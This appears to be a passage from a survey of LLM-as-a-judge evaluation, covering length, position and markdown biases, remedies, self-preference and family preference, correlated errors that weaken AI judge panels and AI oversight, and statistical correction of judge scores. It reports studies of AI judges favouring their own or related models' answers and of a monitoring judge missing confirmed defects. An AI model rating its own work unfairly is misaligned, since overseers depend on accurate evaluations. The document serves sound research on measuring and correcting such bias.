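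Zarei and colleagues used the same kind of correlation and got about +0.25. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, though it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. Bias doesn't explain all of this, since a longer summary can include more of the article. When the researchers limited every summary to 10% of the article's length, the longer one won 57% and the correlation fell to +0.16. The remaining differences averaged about one word, which is unlikely to sway a judge. Perhaps the models that wrote better summaries also tended to use slightly more of the limit.

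The kind of padding also matters. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found that obvious filler lowered an answer's chances, while empty clauses that sounded authoritative could raise them. Zheng and colleagues padded answers by repetition, as *BabelJudge* also does, and a good judge can easily notice that. Soumik instead had Gemini 2.5 Flash elaborate on the answers, which is harder to recognise as padding, but in 16 of the 50 pairs the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original.

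The judge's instructions can also create a preference for length. When Soumik told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its preference for the longer answer rose from −0.04 to +0.26. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning in models that had it.

It isn't always clear whether added words should affect a judge's verdict. Chen and colleagues asked three people whether edits to scientific sentences changed the sentences' claims. For edits that only elaborated, pairs of these people agreed just 40% of the time on average, and the researchers had to drop every test that changed length. Even a filler phrase like "as is well known" adds a claim. Judges are also right to prefer a longer answer when the extra text is useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, each of the five judges preferred the full version at least 88% of the time.

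### Style

The largest effect in Soumik's study came from formatting. Judges compared two versions of the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale as before, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

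The judges might prefer markdown because it is easier to read. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% for GPT-4o. Two people are too few to settle what readers prefer, especially as these two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The judges' preference also varied by subject. Claude always chose markdown for mathematics but showed no preference in creative writing, so part of the apparent bias may reflect when lists and headings help.

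An answer's formatting, even its blank lines, can affect a judge's verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND that rewrites answers to test a judge. Changes to spacing and indentation caused more errors than paraphrasing or changes in length on two of the three benchmarks where all these edits were tried, but each test used only about ten answers. Chen and colleagues found that reformatting changed just 2.9% of verdicts, but they had chosen each judge's cut-off between verdicts so that harmless edits would rarely change the result.

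### Remedies and their costs

Zheng and colleagues' main remedy was to judge each pair in both orders and call a contradiction a tie. This doubles the cost. Soumik tested it along with other remedies, and the table shows how much each changed the judges' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a plain prompt:

| Remedy | Calls per pair | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, contradiction counts as a tie | 2 | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
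| Scores on five criteria | 1 | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | +0.2 to +7.2 | 0 to +13.0 |
| All three together | 2 | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

Judging in both orders seems to help on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, but much of this difference comes from how the benchmarks treat ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while four of the five judges did so only 3 to 4% of the time with the plain prompt. Judging in both orders produces more ties, which brings the judges' verdicts closer to people's. In LLMBar's misleading pairs, one answer is always better, so every tie counts as an error.

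A contradictory pair of verdicts contains little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with JudgeBench's answer key. When swapping the order of the answers would have changed the verdict, the original verdict was right 47 to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Calling these pairs ties therefore loses almost no information in a ranking that counts a tie as half a win. The study also partly predicted from a model's internal activity which verdicts would change, so some of the second calls might be unnecessary.

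Putting the answers in random order costs nothing extra. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 30% of comparisons regardless of quality, and model A deserves to win 70% of the time. A's win rate would be

A always first: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 79%

random order: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 64%

Randomizing the order removes A's unfair advantage but pulls its score towards 50%. Judging each pair in both orders and counting ties as half a win also gives 64% on average, with less random variation, and shows which comparisons depended on the order.

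Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency in the 2023 swap test from 65.0% to 77.5%. It also made each call four times as expensive and didn't improve agreement with people. With the same examples, GPT-3.5 went from favouring the first answer to favouring the second.

For length, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* corrects the scores afterwards. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's. In simplified form,

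log-odds of winning = m + q + c × d,

where m depends on the model, q on the instruction and d is the difference in length. The corrected win rate is what the formula predicts when d = 0. If m is 0.1, q is 0 and the extra length contributes 0.5, the win rate falls from 65% to 52%. The correction needs no further calls to the judge, and it raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98.

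Such a correction can also take away credit that a longer answer deserves. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, one Claude Haiku judge had barely any bias toward elaboration, so correcting for it reduced the share of the best items that the judge placed at the top from 0.93 to 0.87. Zarei and colleagues avoided the problem by controlling length before judging. A program counted the words in each summary and sent it back to the model until it was within 10% of the target length. After 100 attempts, 4 of 800 summaries missed the target. This method suits summaries, but if it were applied to ordinary chatbot answers, the test would no longer measure how the chatbot normally writes.

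Detailed rubrics alone did little in Soumik's tests. The best result on MT-Bench came from combining a rubric with reasoning and judging each pair of answers in both orders. With this combination, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement with people at about $0.001 per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 improved most, from 58.0% to 69.5%, but cost about 15 times as much. The combination also raised Llama's preference for longer answers from +0.44 to +0.56, and no remedy reduced this bias in every judge. Reasoning alone lowered Claude's style bias from +0.68 to +0.49, but Claude still strongly preferred markdown. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before the judge sees them.

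### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

A judge that always picks the first answer has perfect test-retest reliability, because it gives the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt, yet it ignores what the answers say. It is right half the time if the better answer comes first in half the pairs, and every time if the better answer always comes first. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order in RewardBench, a set of paired better and worse answers, because a standard way of loading it put the better answer first in every pair.

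A judge can be reliable, giving the same result each time, without being valid, which means measuring what the researcher intended to measure. Swapping the answers would expose a judge that chooses by position, but not one that always picks the longer answer. A judge that calls everything a tie would pass the swap, padding and style tests. Zarei and colleagues reduced contradictions between the two orders by 44 to 65% by letting judges answer "equal" and having them reflect on each criterion first. This improvement is hard to interpret, because a judge can also avoid contradictions by answering "equal" more often. In 2023, GPT-4 was especially consistent on mathematics, yet it often accepted wrong solutions.

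Raw agreement with people can mislead too. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found kappas 34 to 41 points below raw agreement, partly because of how they treated ties. Soumik, who counted ties in both figures, found a smaller gap of about 20 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 66% agreement and a kappa of 0.455. Rules based on surface features can also score well on a flawed benchmark. RewardBench's designers tried to prevent judges from winning by choosing longer answers, but Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter one is right 59.7% of the time.

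A fuller test therefore includes changes that should alter the verdict. Chen and colleagues had seven models judge whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some of their edits changed only the wording or layout. Others made the claim broader, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins", or more certain, by removing a word like "may". They kept an edit only if at least two of three human readers confirmed its effect.

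On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. They responded to 21% of removed hedges. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56% of the meaningful edits. Most of the seven judges were small, inexpensive models, and requiring each to ignore at least 90% of harmless edits made it less responsive to meaningful ones. A stronger judge or a looser cut-off would probably catch more. A swap or padding test alone would not have revealed that the judges missed so many changes in meaning.

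## Checking whether judges favour their own kind and share each other's errors

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own answers higher than their quality warrants. It could distort any ranking in which one model is both contestant and judge, as GPT-4 was on MT-Bench. Swapping, padding or reformatting two answers can't reveal it, because these changes don't alter which model wrote each answer.

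A judge that picks its own answer isn't necessarily biased. Suppose GPT-4 has added up a bill and got $295, and now has to choose between that answer and another model's $280. It might pick $295 because that is the correct total, because it recognises the answer as its own, because the wording is familiar, or because it makes the same mistake in checking the sum as it made in doing it. Each explanation needs a different test:

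| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The answer is better | Compare the verdict with an answer key or with people's votes |
| The judge recognises its own answer | Change the author's name in the prompt, or train the judge to recognise its writing, and see whether its preference changes |
| The style is familiar | Measure how predictable the judge finds each text, or have it judge answers by closely related models |
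| The judge repeats its own mistake | Replace its wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question |

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues compared the win rate that each judge gave itself with the win rate that people gave it. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 points higher. But both judges favoured some other models too, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so the researchers called the result inconclusive. Even a clear gap would have been hard to interpret, because if GPT-4 rates detail more highly than people do, it will probably write detailed answers and also reward them, whichever model wrote them.

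### Whether recognition causes preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which the model had written. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

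GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. It also preferred its own summaries more strongly than their quality seemed to justify. In 900 comparisons, people chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, much narrower leads than in GPT-4's own judgments.

GPT-4 could hardly recognise its own writing without a second text for comparison. When it saw a single summary, the average probability it gave of being the author was 4% for its own summaries and 20% for Llama 2's.

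If recognition causes self-preference, a model that gets better at recognising its own writing should also favour it more. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, though not GPT-4, to say which of two summaries was their own. With 500 training examples, both models passed 90% accuracy, and across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend.

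The researchers also tried naming each summary's author in the prompt. On one of their two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labelled with its own name, even when the names were swapped. On the other set, the names made no clear difference.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove causation. A model that has learned to pick its own summary from a pair may keep picking it when asked which is better, because the two prompts look almost the same. The test with names also doesn't explain self-preference in ordinary experiments, where judges usually don't see names.

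### Comparing one wrong answer with another

A model that judges its own answer against another model's can give itself undeserved credit only when its own answer is worse. It usually got those questions wrong because they were hard for it, which also makes it a poor judge of any answers to them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had mistaken much of the resulting error for self-preference.

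They first split a judge's overall bias, the difference between how often it prefers its own answer and how often that answer is better, into two parts:

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − v)

Here a is the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer really is better, v is how often it prefers its own answer in those cases, and u is how often it prefers its own answer when the other one is better. Suppose a = 80%, u = 50% and v = 87.5%. The bias is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.125 = 0, even though the judge prefers its own answer in half the cases where the other one is better. The researchers therefore focused on u.

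For each question that a judge had got wrong, they measured the probability that it would prefer its wrong answer to a correct one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. The question is equally hard both times, so any extra preference for the judge's own answer is better evidence of self-preference. They ran this test on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects. These are three of the eleven judges, with the fourth column worked out by subtraction:

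| Judge | Questions it got wrong | Preferred its own wrong answer | Preferred another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 129 (MATH500) | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 (MATH500) | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20 (MATH500) | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 145 (MMLU) | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
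| Qwen2.5 72B | 50 (MMLU) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own wrong mathematics answers about a third of the time, but it preferred other models' wrong answers slightly more often, so the first figure is not evidence of self-preference. Across all eleven judges, comparing preferences for their own and other models' wrong answers removed nearly 99% of the apparent self-preference on MATH500. Only two judges still had a statistically reliable preference for themselves on that dataset, compared with seven on MMLU. Over nine datasets, the comparison accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that the earlier methods would have reported.

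Strong models get few questions wrong, so this test can easily miss a modest preference in the judges that matter most. It may also subtract part of the bias itself, for example when a Qwen judge favours all Qwen models and the replacement answer comes from one of them.

To check whether judges were just repeating their mistakes, Roytburg and colleagues also ran the test using only replacements that gave the same wrong result as the judge's own answer. The findings were similar but less precise, so the preference that remains on MMLU is unlikely to come only from agreeing with a particular wrong result. The researchers suggest that the judges may be responding to a style of argument they learned in training. Having the judges reason first didn't reliably reduce this preference, and several Qwen models favoured themselves more when they reasoned first.

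The researchers also repeated the news-summary experiment, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. They call the judge GPT-4 in their results but GPT-4o in their description of the set-up. It preferred its own worse summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than other models' worse summaries, the opposite of self-preference. This weakens the 2024 finding considerably, but it depends on GPT-5's assessment of summaries, which have no correct answer.

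### When there is no correct answer

For open-ended questions, researchers can test whether a judge chooses its own answer over an equally good one. Yang, Hu and colleagues did this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (April 2026), using 20 models and 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. They compared how often a judge chose its own answer from such a pair with a baseline from pairs that didn't include its answers.

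More capable models were often as biased as weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. Having the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed between answers counted as equal, so some of those pairs probably weren't equal. Three human experts sorted answers to the same questions into groups of equal quality, and the scores matched the experts' judgements on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

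Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided having to match answers for quality. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing the authors' names. For each answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average place from the other seven judges − place from its own judge.

Because every judge ranks the same answers, a model gets no credit here for writing good ones. All eight models put their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. Four of them appear below, with average places worked out from the published differences and win rates:

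| Model | Place from the other judges | Place from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.68 | 1.74 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.66 | 1.44 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.01 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.00 | 6.68 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 seems much less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its bias score could hardly have been higher, because the other judges already ranked its answers around second, leaving only about one place to gain. Raw scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competition, evidently because it marked other models' answers even more strictly.

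When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer on 200 of the questions, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. If judges favoured their own names, it should have risen. Self-preference also remained when the researchers removed the scoring criteria. The most likely remaining cause is that a model writes and judges by the same standards. If those standards include listing every exception in a medical answer, for example, the model will write answers that do so and rank them highly. Whether this is a fault depends on whether doctors share those standards, and the researchers had not finished collecting doctors' opinions.

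### Preference for relatives

A judge can favour models from its own family even when its own answers are excluded. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested for this family preference using four families of open-weight models and 194 prompts. One judge from each family compared every pair of families' answers in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge assessed an answer it had written.

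The obvious measure compares how often the Qwen judge supports Qwen with how often it supports the other families. This makes Qwen look strongly biased, but Qwen's answers were also the best of the four. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with the other judges' support for Qwen removes that advantage. In this table, a win counts as 1 and a tie as half:

| Family | Own judge's support for it | Own judge's support for the rest | Other judges' support for it | Obvious measure | Corrected measure |
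|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

Yi's judge supported Yi's weak answers more than the other judges did, and by as wide a margin as Qwen's judge supported Qwen's strong ones, even though Yi's judge seems perfectly fair on the obvious measure. The corrected preference averaged 6.7 percentage points and didn't shrink when the researchers took human verdicts on a sample of the pairs into account.

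Predictability may explain much of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. The geometric mean probability that a judge assigned to each token was about 0.50 for answers from its own family and 0.25 for answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the effect of family fell by 61%. That doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since some other quality could make a text both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge. A cleaner test would make answers more predictable without changing how good they are.

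The judges in this study also chose a different winner in 55% of pairs when the order within the pair changed, and the Gemma judge did so in 79%. The researchers counted these cases as ties, which hides any family preference in those pairs. All the models were several generations old by 2026, so the exact effect sizes may not apply to newer judges.

Training can make models similar even when different companies built them. If a smaller model learns from examples written by GPT-4, it may pick up GPT-4's style, and GPT-4 may then prefer the smaller model's answers. Dawei Li and colleagues call this preference leakage in a 2026 conference paper of that name. Vicuna's first evaluation had the same weakness, because GPT-4 judged a model that had learned from conversations with ChatGPT, another OpenAI product. The evaluation doesn't show whether this raised Vicuna's score.

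The corrected measure can be adapted to test for leakage. An experimenter could train two copies of the same base model, one on GPT-4's answers and the other on Claude's, then have GPT-4 and Claude each judge the two students' work. If GPT-4 gave its own student a 60% win rate and Claude gave that student 50%, the 10-point gap would have to come from the judges, because both judged the same answers.

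### When models make the same mistakes

A judge can also favour similar models simply because it makes the same factual errors. If it wrongly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, it will mark "Sydney" as correct and "Canberra" as wrong, whichever model wrote the answer, so models that make the same mistake will get higher marks.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this by measuring how much models' errors overlap. They started from an existing measure called error consistency, which corrects for chance in the same way as kappa:

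k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed value is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected value is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. For two models that are each 90% accurate,

expected = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the models are in fact right or wrong together on 92% of items,

k = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

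When agreement between the two models rises from 82% to 92%, each becomes much less able to catch the other's errors. They still disagree on 8% of items, where only one of them is wrong, so each is wrong alone on 4%. Each is wrong on 10% in total, so both are wrong on 6%, compared with 1% if their errors were unrelated. When one model makes a mistake, the other is therefore also wrong 60% of the time.

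Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, fixes both problems. For each multiple-choice question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and the other gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the models choose different options but their agreement is 0.50. If the first model instead gives 0.99 and 0.01, and the second still gives 0.51 and 0.49, they choose the same option but their agreement is only 0.51. CAPA then corrects for chance with the same formula as k.

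The researchers had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key, but the researchers knew how accurate each model was on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41%).

The same pattern held between models from different families. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The relationship was generally weaker for larger judges. Many leaderboards exclude the judge from their rankings to be fair, but models that make similar errors to the judge still have an advantage.

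Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different developers had built them. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. All these results are correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing its capability. If the trend has continued since 2025, the best judges may be especially likely to miss the errors of the best models. In training, a student model gained more from a teacher's labels when the teacher was less like it.

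### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers often use several judges in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90%

of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, and the extra judges add nothing.

The formula that gives the value of repeated measurements also applies to judges. With an average error correlation of r, n judges are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones:

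| r | 3 judges | 8 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

If the correlation between judges' errors is r = 0.3, eight judges are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. A thousand would be equivalent to only 3.3, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r, the correlation between judges' errors, for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A judge was counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Five of the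 nine were enough to reach 90% of that figure.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time, which is useful but far below the 99.99% that nine independent judges would reach.

The panel also did no better than its best member:

| Dataset | Panel | Best single judge |
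|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because nobody knows which judge is best without an answer key. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A researcher who picked GPT-4o mini for MNLI would have got 64.4%, so a panel protects against a bad choice. Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people often disagreed about them too. But Kohli found that item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges on MNLI. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap.

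Choosing judges from different families reduces shared errors somewhat. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 open-weight models from five families by reading their internal activity. The error correlation averaged 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. By the formula, eight judges from the same family would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent judges, and eight from different families to about 2.8. Auto-Arena's rule that no judge may be related to the debaters is therefore a sensible protection against family preference, but it leaves most of the shared errors in place.

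### Eight AI reviewers

Scientific peer review depends on different reviewers noticing different problems. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested whether a panel of models can do this, using 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Eight models from different families reviewed the papers, and the researchers compared these reviews with the recorded human ones.

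Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers' scores as closely as other human reviewers did, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 agreed most closely. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's, and their combined reviews missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

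The formula gives 2.6 for eight judges at r = 0.3, which happens to fall within the range of 2.4 to 3.0. But the formula's result is a number of independent judges of the same quality, while Wei and colleagues counted human reviewers, who also share some errors.

The study judges the models against human reviews, and conference reviewers can be wrong. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the main measure of missed weaknesses leaves out problems that only the models noticed. That could matter a great deal, because other studies rate AI reviews highly. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

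For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 comments from AI and human reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers matched even the best-rated human reviewers and made valid criticisms that people had missed, but their comments overlapped with one another far more than the human reviewers' comments did. An editor may therefore get one more careful reading from a model, but asking several more models would add much less than asking the same number of people.

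Wei and colleagues also followed the models through the later stages of review, in which authors reply, reviewers discuss the paper and a senior reviewer, the area chair, decides. The models changed their scores together, and their shared errors persisted. Newsroom America reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their scores became more similar but no closer to people's. This supports the suspicion that Auto-Arena's judges may have been copying each other when they agreed more after a discussion.

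In a separate test, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine contradicted the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because the real decisions had drawn on the human reviews. The researchers tried six remedies, including using a more varied panel, pointing out weaknesses the models had missed and discouraging them from conforming. None both made the models' judgements independent and improved the panel's scores.

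## Measuring a judge against known answers and correcting its scores

A panel of judges can't remove an error that all its members share, but researchers can measure that error and subtract it. To do so, they need a calibration set, a sample of answers that the judge has scored and that also have true labels from people or an answer key.

### Correcting a raw score

Suppose a judge marks each of a chatbot's answers correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers it rejects. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed in 1978 how to use these two numbers to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to model judges. In practice it works like this:

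1. Settle the judge's model version, prompt and settings.
2. Draw a random sample of answers and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Run the judge on the same sample and calculate q₁ and q₀.
4. Run the judge on the test answers and calculate p, the share it accepts.
5. Estimate θ, the true share of correct answers, as (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).
6. Report an interval that allows for chance in both the test answers and the calibration set.

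The formula follows from counting what the judge accepts. It accepts a share q₁ of the correct answers and wrongly accepts a share 1 − q₀ of the rest, so

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀),

and solving for θ gives step 5.

Take a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. If 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, it accepts 630 of those and 90 of the 300 wrong ones, for a raw score of 72%. The correction recovers the true figure:

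(0.72 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.6 = 70%.

A raw score of 66% becomes 0.36 / 0.6 = 60%. The two models' raw scores are 6 points apart, but the real gap is 10 because the weaker model gives more wrong answers and so gets more undeserved credit. With this judge, raw scores are too high for models less than 75% accurate and too low for models above that.

Steps 1 and 2 are easy to get wrong. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at its mistakes on the calibration set. Doing so makes the judge perform better on those items than on new ones, so the correction will be too small. Researchers should tune the prompt on separate data. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which would have biased their answers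 towards it, as the paper acknowledges.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

With n test answers, m₁ correct calibration answers and m₀ incorrect ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

For the raw score of 72%, with 1,000 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00020, 0.00019 and 0.00044. Dividing their sum by 0.6² gives 0.0023. The square root is 0.048, and 1.96 times that gives a 95% interval of 70% ± 9.4 points. (Lee and colleagues add a small adjustment that makes the interval more reliable for small samples.)

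Scoring more test answers hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Even with unlimited test answers, the interval would be ± 8.2 points. An interval that ignores the judge's errors would be only about ± 3 points, but it would be centered on the wrong number. For the model that is really 60% accurate, it would run from 63% to 69%. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy at all but a few levels, while the intervals from their method contained it about 95% of the time.

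The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by J magnifies errors in p, q₀ and q₁, so if J fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the same errors would affect the corrected score three times as much.

Correcting a judge's scores with a small calibration set can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a judge to check whether films and products that models recommended were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the calibration set had only three items that were not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

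The correction also can't recover problems that a judge never reports. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitored agents that handled customers' transactions. It flagged no defects in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. If the formula is used to estimate the rate of defective outputs instead of correct ones, p is 0, so the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the judge's error rates.

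When an event is rare, false positives can make up a large share of even a good judge's count. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, and tested it on 164 labelled pairs. It correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 different ones. With those error rates, if GPT-5.4 labelled 5% of pairs as similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%. The study applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, but the labelled set included no pairs in which people had written both comments. GPT-5.4 may be less reliable at recognising similar points when people make them, which would affect the finding that AI reviewers overlap more than human reviewers do.

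### One correction for two models

Labelling answers from every model is expensive, so it is tempting to measure the judge once and use the same q₁ and q₀ for all of them. When two models share a correction, q₀ cancels out of the difference between their scores:

difference = (p_A − p_B) / J.

The uncertainty also shrinks. The models at 70% and 60% each have an interval of more than 9 points either way, but if the judge treats them alike, the gap between them is 10 ± 7 points.

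But a judge may be more lenient towards one model, for instance because the judge and that model make the same mistakes. Suppose model A is 65% accurate and the judge has the error rates above on its answers. Model B is 60% accurate, and the judge accepts half of its wrong answers, so q₀ is 0.5 for B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 65% | 60% |
| Raw score | 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 69% | 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 74% |
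| Corrected with A's error rates | 65% | 73% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 65% | 60% |

A is 5 points better than B, but the shared correction puts it 8 points behind. With 1,000 test answers per model and the same calibration set as before, the 95% interval for B's supposed lead runs from about 2 to 15 points, so the wrong result also looks statistically reliable. The raw scores already wrongly put B ahead by 5 points. A shared correction only divides that gap by J, so it can never change the models' order, and here it widened B's false lead to 8 points.

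Correcting each model's score with the error rates measured for that model gives the right result on average. But with 100 calibration answers of each kind per model, the result is 5 ± 18 points, which is too uncertain to show which model is better.

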